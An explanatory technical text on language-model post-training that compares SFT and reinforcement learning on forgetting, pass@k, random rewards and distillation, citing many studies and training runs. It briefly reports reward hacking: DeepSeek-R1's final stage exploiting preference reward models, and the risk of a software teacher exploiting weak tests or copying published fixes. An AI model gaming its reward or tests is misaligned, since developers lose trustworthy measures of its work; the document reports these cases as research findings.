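Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills during new training. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it by comparing 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or programming, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general skills were 33.2 points lower on average after SFT. One nutrition model responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. The original models could often make good use of a fine-tuned model's answer when it was included in the prompt. This method recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance, but it requires running two models for every question.

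That comparison did not include reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task at a time with each method and measured the average change on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives gains on the training task and losses on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement.

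| Model and method | IFEval gain | Loss elsewhere | MMLU gain | Loss elsewhere | Countdown gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO forgot little, and not because they learned less. GRPO's largest gain was on Countdown, and the Llama model made it without getting worse at other tasks. Lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes over the data.

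In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same difference after accounting for the choice of settings. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and compared models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier skills. SFT models lost more of theirs as they improved on the new task, most of all in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a substantial loss.

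By contrast, Ren and colleagues' 14B model got better at following instructions after SFT on mathematics. It was a base model with no special training in following instructions, so it had less of that ability to lose than the models in the forgetting experiments, which had that training. Stopping SFT too early is unlikely to explain all of the forgetting, because the public models that Tang and colleagues tested were finished products.

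### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The most thorough test used a small network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing. The network was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even number, and tested on how well it still recognized clothing. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's parameters had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

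The divisor problem shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model. In the earlier three-option version, the model factors 360 with probability 0.15, lists pairs of divisors with probability 0.10 and makes a mistaken step with probability 0.75. Any mix of the two correct methods would make the model right every time, but some mixes are much further from the starting model than others.

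| Methods used after training | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 60% factoring, 40% listing | 1.39 |
| Only factoring | 1.90 |
| Only listing | 2.30 |
| Only a method that had a probability of 0.001 | 6.91 |

The first row keeps the two methods in their original proportion of 3 to 2, which makes it the mix of correct answers closest to the original model. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures produces this mix. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the policy gradient converges to the correct policy nearest to its starting point. SFT instead moves the model toward the mix in its demonstrations, which may be the one in the last row.

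The table and the proof measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, averaging over the trained model's text. In the digit experiment this version predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.

If forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, SFT with the right targets should do as well as reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels that would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model in accuracy and forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much more forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, probably because the Qwen student already wrote more like the teacher.

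Distance does not fully explain forgetting, however. Chen and colleagues report that the link between forgetting and KL divergence did not always hold in their experiments. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two runs whose outputs had moved almost equally far from the starting model, on a measure other than KL divergence. The model trained with SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on a teacher's corrections to its own text retained 95%. The experiment was small, but if distance alone determined forgetting, the two models should have retained similar amounts.

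### The reward or the source of the text

GRPO may cause less forgetting because it trains on the current model's own text or because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors by testing all four combinations on the chemistry questions. For the combination of outside text and wrong answers, they used SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

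| Source of the text | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Outside source | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Whether the model kept its earlier skills depended only on the source of its training samples. SFT on the current model's accepted samples, which amounts to REINFORCE with these rewards, can therefore preserve those skills without training on wrong answers.

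Chen and colleagues ruled out two other features of GRPO as explanations for why it causes little forgetting. Removing its KL penalty hardly changed how much the models forgot, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which has no group baseline, taught the models less than GRPO did but caused about as little forgetting in most cases.

They also tested how recent the samples have to be. SFT on correct answers that the starting model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes less compute than sampling at every step.

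The failure with old samples is surprising, because the starting model's own correct answers are the targets closest to what it already writes. Training repeatedly on a fixed set probably teaches the model those particular texts, which are only a few of the correct answers it could have written. Drawing new samples as the model changes corrects for this.

The clearest evidence comes from a method that uses no reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes a demonstration. The student writes a response, and training moves its predictions toward the teacher's predictions for the same text. Models trained this way learned new tasks better and forgot much less than models trained with SFT on the same demonstrations.

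*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applied a similar method to programming problems and balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. With ordinary SFT on the teacher's successful answers, the model learned less and forgot more. The teacher was the same model in both cases, so the difference came from whose text the student trained on. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason by proving that, in a simplified model of reasoning, self-distillation keeps the old routes to correct answers, while SFT overwrites those that conflict with the new ones.

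Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy text through the two directions of KL divergence, as Lambert also does in his textbook. SFT averages over the target's text and has to make all of it likely, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own text and can match only part of the target. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less, as one might expect from a method that tries to cover the whole target. When the model had one curve for old skills and another for new ones, reinforcement learning moved only the new curve, while SFT also took probability away from the old one. A language model with many separate skills is probably more like the second case.

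### Correct answers in a new style

Copying a teacher can cause errors even if the teacher is always right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple model that answers each question with a single token. Several tokens have the same meaning, such as "4" and "four", and each teacher uses some of them more often than others.

Suppose the model has three ways to say yes and three ways to say no, and it outputs the one with the highest score. On an old question, every "yes" scores 1.0 and every "no" scores 0.8, so the model correctly answers yes. SFT on a new task then teaches it to prefer one form of "no", which raises that form's score by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.2 each. The average score for "no" is still 0.8, but the preferred form now scores 1.2, so the model wrongly answers no.

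Reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally. Liang and colleagues prove that, if the model starts with no preference among correct wordings and its gradients are exact, it never develops one. SFT can introduce errors on both the old and the new task, even in a model that began with none. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate they tried. With only 25 samples per task, reinforcement learning also caused some errors, but fewer. The difference between the two methods disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wording and the updates averaged over many samples.

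The errors can also be temporary, because further SFT on the new task eventually removes them if the steps are small enough. This resembles the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw in full-sized models. The proof applies only to single-token answers from a linear model. It shows that differences in style are enough to cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in real language models they explain.

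### Choosing between them

A low starting success rate favors SFT if good demonstrations exist. One demonstration can show the model a method it almost never finds, whereas GRPO would rarely sample a correct answer to reinforce. The demonstrations should include the reasoning, pass the verifier and come from a teacher whose writing is close to the model's own. Training on long traces takes several passes through the data and a model large enough to learn from them. SFT on short or careless solutions can make the model worse.

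Reinforcement learning is the better choice when the verifier is reliable, the model already solves some of the problems and no strong teacher is available. The case is stronger if the model must keep other skills. A developer who prefers SFT for its simplicity can get much of the same protection against forgetting by training on the model's own samples that the verifier accepts, and drawing new samples for every pass. When there are demonstrations but no verifier, self-distillation is the most promising option.

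To help decide whether reinforcement learning is worthwhile after SFT, the developer can sample eight completions for each problem the model still fails to solve. If some of them pass, GRPO is worth trying. If all eight fail in the same way, new demonstrations or hints are likely to help more.

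## Whether the training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Most of the dispute concerns the difference between pass@1 and pass@k.

### Two problems and 64 attempts

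Suppose training raises a model's probability of solving the divisor problem from 0.25 to 0.9 but lowers its probability of solving a harder problem from 0.05 to 0.001.

| | Divisor problem | Harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 5% | 15% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is three times as accurate. With six or more attempts, the original model does better.

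GRPO could produce this result. At $p=0.05$, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and provide no learning signal. Meanwhile, training on the divisor problem changes parameters that both problems share, which can make the model less likely to use the method required for the harder problem.

### Where the curves cross

DeepSeek saw an early sign of this pattern when it introduced GRPO in 2024. On GSM8K and MATH, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote among several samples, but not pass@k. The researchers suggested that GRPO had made correct answers more common without improving the model's basic abilities.

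In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea much more widely. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. On six mathematics benchmarks, they allowed between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images.

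The trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the original model solved those 19 and four more. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues also compared algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256, on MATH-500 and on harder competition problems from Omni-MATH.

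| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 | Omni-MATH, 256 | MATH-500, 1 | MATH-500, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Models trained with PPO and RLOO did at least as well as the original model even with 256 attempts, and the GRPO model was close to it after 150 steps. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. RLVR therefore doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts.

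Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind the original when both had many attempts. Sampling 32 completions per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts every correct answer, including lucky ones. If a model never reasons soundly about the divisor problem but reaches 24 by accident once in 16 attempts, its pass@64 is 98%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time.

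Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a completion only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each completion several times. The original Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the version trained in *DAPO* on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew. The trained model led on the stricter measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The two models differed less on MATH-500, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

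Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favors sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of the model's attempts at the divisor problem use sound reasoning and are always right, while one in 16 of its unsound attempts is right. Its overall success probability is 0.25, as in the running example. Sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.73 and unsound ones −0.43. If a faulty shortcut led to the right answer more often than sound reasoning, GRPO would reinforce the shortcut instead.

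Lucky answers don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. A program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, yet the original models caught up in programming too. Yue and colleagues also removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and the remaining 18 gave a similar pattern. They then read the original model's correct solutions to the hardest of these problems and, leaving out one ambiguous case, found at least one sound solution for five of the six. These checks cover few problems. Wen and colleagues' check is much larger, but it covers one pair of models and depends on another model's judgment.

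### Longer training, unsolved problems and variety

ProRL, a 2025 project, claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's researchers found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had used a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model could explore much. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's score with 256 attempts fell as training continued, so longer training can't be enough by itself. A wider range of tasks may matter more. Wen and colleagues also cite the model AceReason-Nemotron, whose gains in pass@k were statistically significant up to 1,024 attempts.

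RLVR has little to reinforce on problems that a model almost never solves. Rahman and colleagues left their smaller models out of an experiment on graph puzzles because those models never produced a correct answer in 16 samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by adding a teacher. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, up to 256, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near its limit, and then applied GRPO. They repeated the process twice with the improved model. This raised the share of competition problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions probably supplied some of the new methods, so the result is evidence for combining SFT with reinforcement learning,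 not for reinforcement learning alone.

A model that scores near zero may still have much to build on. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its development. At first, both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

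Objectives that favor variety can also avoid the loss in pass@k. When given many attempts, models trained with MaxRL or NOPO usually solved more problems than they did before training. The losses therefore seem to come partly from GRPO's objective and not from learning with a verifier in itself.

But a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned something new. If training raises the success probability on a problem from 0.0005 to 0.01, pass@512 rises from 23% to 99%, even though the original model could already solve the problem. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as ability. A solution that appears once in 2,000 attempts is of little use to someone who reads one answer, but reinforcement learning can build on it if the training run samples it.

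### A few tokens in every hundred

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, May 2026) gave an original model and its trained version the same partial solutions to MATH-500 problems and compared their most likely next tokens. The table shows how often the trained model's most likely token differed from the original model's, and whether the new token had been among the original model's five most likely.

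| Model and training | Different, in the original's top five | Different, outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% |

When training changed which token the model preferred, the new token was usually close to the original model's second choice. The changes were concentrated where the original model was uncertain, and its entropy there was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues report the same pattern for RLOO. PPO changed nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO in the 7B model, but the PPO run also used about seven times as many problems, so the algorithm may not be the cause.

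They then let the original model write solutions, but replaced its token wherever the trained model preferred another. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which is unsurprising because both models always chose their most likely token, so the procedure was almost the same as copying the trained model's solution. A better test used the trained model's choices only where the original model was uncertain, which affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy for the 7B GRPO model and came close for the PPO model, while random replacements did not help.

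Training that changes only a few tokens can still greatly change what a model solves. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 1% is ten tokens. If the original model chose each of those ten with probability 0.3, it would choose all ten about once in 170,000 attempts.

Akgül and colleagues also trained models with a method called ReasonMaxxer, which samples 20 completions for each of 50 problems only once and trains mainly on the uncertain tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a public GRPO model and 48.5% for a public PPO model. Training cost about \$5, compared with estimates of \$600 for the GRPO model and \$6,300 for the PPO model.

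ReasonMaxxer uses GRPO's advantages and resembles a single round of GRPO on selected tokens, although the paper presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It has not yet matched the strongest training runs. With Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 11.7% on AIME 2024, more than the two public models in the comparison but less than the 50% that *DAPO* reached from the same base model.

### Gains from random rewards and one example

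If a model already has the ability, training may bring it out even without correct feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
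| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

With Qwen, random rewards achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage even with Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

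Much of the gain came from a habit specific to the Qwen2.5-Math models. Before training, the 7B model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

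The starting score may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a good prompt before anyone claims that training improved its reasoning. Graphcore Research gives the disputed starting accuracy as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If that figure and the final scores are correct, the gain falls to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones.

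*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward for correctness but trained on a single problem. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. The method worked with both GRPO and PPO. For some choices of problem, accuracy on the test sets kept improving for more than a thousand steps after the model had mastered that problem.

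The answer to one training problem that worked is a wind speed of $\sqrt[3]{2048}$, or 12.7 to one decimal place. The reference answer is 12.8, so the verifier rejected the more accurate 12.7, which the original model gave most of the time. The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from this problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain from some examples, and from the full training set, to better answer formatting. Training only for higher entropy, with no reward for answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

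### Clipping and memorized problems

Random rewards are as likely to favor a wrong answer as a right one, so GRPO's updates should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from training on them to clipping, which limits increases in the probability of rare tokens much more than that of common ones. Random updates could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing code. Without clipping, code use and accuracy did not rise consistently, and some runs improved by chance while others got worse.

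*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal and that models other than Qwen also improve. Its own explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. But with random rewards, GRPO also penalizes about as many answers as it rewards, and more of a stronger model's penalized answers will be right.

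A third explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards improved the Qwen model on MATH-500 but eventually made the Llama model worse. On a benchmark of problems the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

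*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. The model may simply have learned to solve some of these questions, so the reasoning is partly circular.

### When eight examples are enough

In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues tried to predict when such weak supervision would work. They trained several models on eight problems with correct rewards and recorded when the training reward leveled off.

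| Model trained on eight mathematics problems | Steps before leveling off | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on AMC by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Models whose reward rose slowly usually did better on new problems. The Llama model's outputs were more varied than the Qwen models', so variety alone was a poor predictor of performance on new problems. Whether a model's reasoning supported its answers before training was a better predictor.

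A weakness of the comparison is that the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, so better formatting could add less to its score than to the Qwen models' scores. Better formatting may also explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points.

Rahman and colleagues tested their explanation by training a Llama base model further before reinforcement learning. SFT on reasoning traces let the model learn from few examples, noisy rewards and rewards based on its own output, but SFT on final solutions alone did not. Additional pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect, which suggests that the difference between Llama and Qwen comes from what each model learned before RLVR.

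### The starting model under random rewards

By October 2026, neither clipping nor memorized problems seemed to fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues got such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. They also got gains with an OLMo-2 model, although that family had not benefited from random rewards in 2025.

In their most informative experiment, they compared the model at the end of its general pretraining with the same model after training on 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. Both versions then trained on the same stored completions with the same random rewards.

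| Completions from | Version trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy in 16 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of completions, so sample quality can't be the whole explanation. The prompt also mattered. When random tokens replaced the question but the instruction to solve a math problem remained, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

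Average gains from random rewards were much smaller than those of the best runs, so looking only at the best runs exaggerates the effect. Choosing the best run by its test accuracy also uses the correct answers, even though the training did not.

The earliest versions of the model gained little even from correct rewards. Later versions gained from correct rewards but not much from random ones, and the versions trained on selected text could make large gains from either. These results and those of Rahman and colleagues shift the question from whether RLVR adds ability to what a model must learn beforehand for RLVR to work.

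The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with random rewards for comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 7.7 points higher after training with correct rewards than with random ones, and this difference is the same whichever starting accuracy is right.

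## How the methods are combined in complete training runs

Most complete training runs use several of these methods in turn, usually starting with SFT so that reinforcement learning has enough correct answers to reinforce. For example, if SFT raises $p$, the probability that an attempt is correct, from 0.005 to 0.25, the share of groups of eight that give GRPO a learning signal rises from 4% to 90%. SFT also teaches the model to put its answer where the verifier can find it. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts, so it can correct mistakes that don't appear in the demonstrations.

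### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without SFT. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company hypothesized that human solutions might limit what the model explored. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. In each step, the model wrote 16 completions for each of 32 problems, and the reward was the sum of a correctness check and a format reward, weighted equally. A weak KL penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point.

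R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose over 10,400 training steps, and majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly on general requests. DeepSeek therefore used R1-Zero's solutions as raw material for a second, four-stage run.

| Stage | Data or reward | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial SFT | Thousands of R1-Zero solutions, rewritten | Readable reasoning |
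| 2. GRPO on reasoning tasks | Rule-based checks, plus the share of words in the right language | Better reasoning |
| 3. SFT on accepted samples | About 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others | Writing, factual questions, software |
| 4. Final GRPO | As in stage 2, with preference reward models added near the end | Helpfulness and safety |

The next table gives percentage scores after each stage. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests, and Aider tests code editing.

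| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Aider | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

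For stage 1, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them in that style, and people checked the results. After SFT on this small set, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics.

GRPO in stage 2 recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek set the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, because a low value removed the gradient from too many tokens. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores, and DeepSeek accepted this for better readability.

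Stage 3 is large-scale rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The samples came from the stage 2 model, but DeepSeek used them to train DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of training the stage 2 model further. The resulting model scored 4 points higher on AIME than the stage 2 model, perhaps because it was trained only on the correct solutions. The 200,000 other samples probably account for much of the gain on Aider and AlpacaEval.

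Stage 4 used the preference reward models only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. When they were used for more steps, the model exploited them, and its programming results fell while the reward kept rising. This stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval but less than 2 on AIME.

The finished R1 was hardly better than R1-Zero at mathematics, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it did worse, scoring 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. It also scored 4 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. The four stages mainly added readable reasoning, better programming and much better handling of general requests.

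### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's final score was about 4 points higher than the main run's score at the end of the main run's first GRPO stage, although the main run had started GRPO far ahead. R1-Zero also took 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for the whole main run, so this result doesn't show that SFT limited the score the main run could reach. But other experiments also suggest that the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint is not always the best place to start RL. In the *PriFT* experiments, for example, the DFT checkpoint scored higher than the ordinary SFT checkpoint before RL but lower afterward.

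The final ranking of DFT, SFT and PriFT-mass matched their pass@16 ranking on another model before any reinforcement learning. Pass@k may therefore be a better guide than pass@1 for choosing a checkpoint.

When Xiaomi fine-tuned MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, it tracked the number of parameters whose gradient was zero (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). A rising count meant that tokens were being distributed less evenly among the experts, and a falling count meant that the model was overfitting. Xiaomi considers a stable count essential for the reinforcement learning that follows.

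### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the models, data and code for its training run in *Olmo 3* (2025). The reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in the same order as Tülu 3, and improved at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version used about 2.3 million reasoning traces for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO, and 105,000 prompts for a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Running RLVR for longer produced a better 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3.1 Think.

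The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. Olmo 3 therefore did not need an equivalent of R1-Zero, whose training took more than two thirds of DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours. The institute also started its non-reasoning models from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, then trained them on answers without traces.

A third set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, goes straight from pretraining to RLVR. Because the pretraining data is public, researchers can check whether it contains the test problems. They can't do this for Qwen, which is one reason the dispute over random rewards has been hard to settle.

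### Training specialists and combining them

A general-purpose model needs reinforcement learning in many domains. Training on one domain after another risks losing the earlier skills. Another option is to mix all the tasks in each batch, as NVIDIA did for the models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Mixing worked well at first, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as the number of domains grew, each one contributed too few samples to a batch.

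During 2026 several developers switched to a third approach, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). They train a separate copy of a shared SFT model for each domain, usually with reinforcement learning, then freeze these copies and use them as teachers. A student model generates its own completions for prompts from every domain, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scores every token. Lambert traces the approach from MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026 to DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models.

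DeepSeek trained its specialist models with SFT and then GRPO. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten of these models entirely replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage. NVIDIA kept a mixed stage, using GRPO in all domains, and followed it with two rounds of distillation. For the second round, it trained additional teachers starting from the improved student. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA instead trained on one domain after another and used distillation midway to limit the loss of earlier skills.

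In these runs, the verifier affects the student largely through its teachers, so a specialist teacher that has learned to exploit weak tests could pass this behavior on to the student. To prevent its software teacher from copying published fixes, NVIDIA deleted future changes from the code repositories and blocked downloads.

### The distillation loss

At each token, the student minimizes the KL divergence between its own predictions and the teacher's:

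$$\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and both models see the same prompt and the same text so far. A cheap estimate uses only the token that the student sampled. The update is then a policy gradient in which each token has the advantage

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

so software for PPO or GRPO can run it with little change. The table applies this to completion 3, with assumed probabilities for both models.

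| Step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Distillation advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 360 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 | −0.58 |
| Forget the factor of 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −0.58 |
| Give the answer as 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.58 |

Distillation rewards the correct factoring and penalizes only the mistake. The final step gets no penalty because the teacher would also answer 12 after that mistake. Distillation also doesn't need a value model or a group of completions. NVIDIA used one completion per prompt and found that more did not help.

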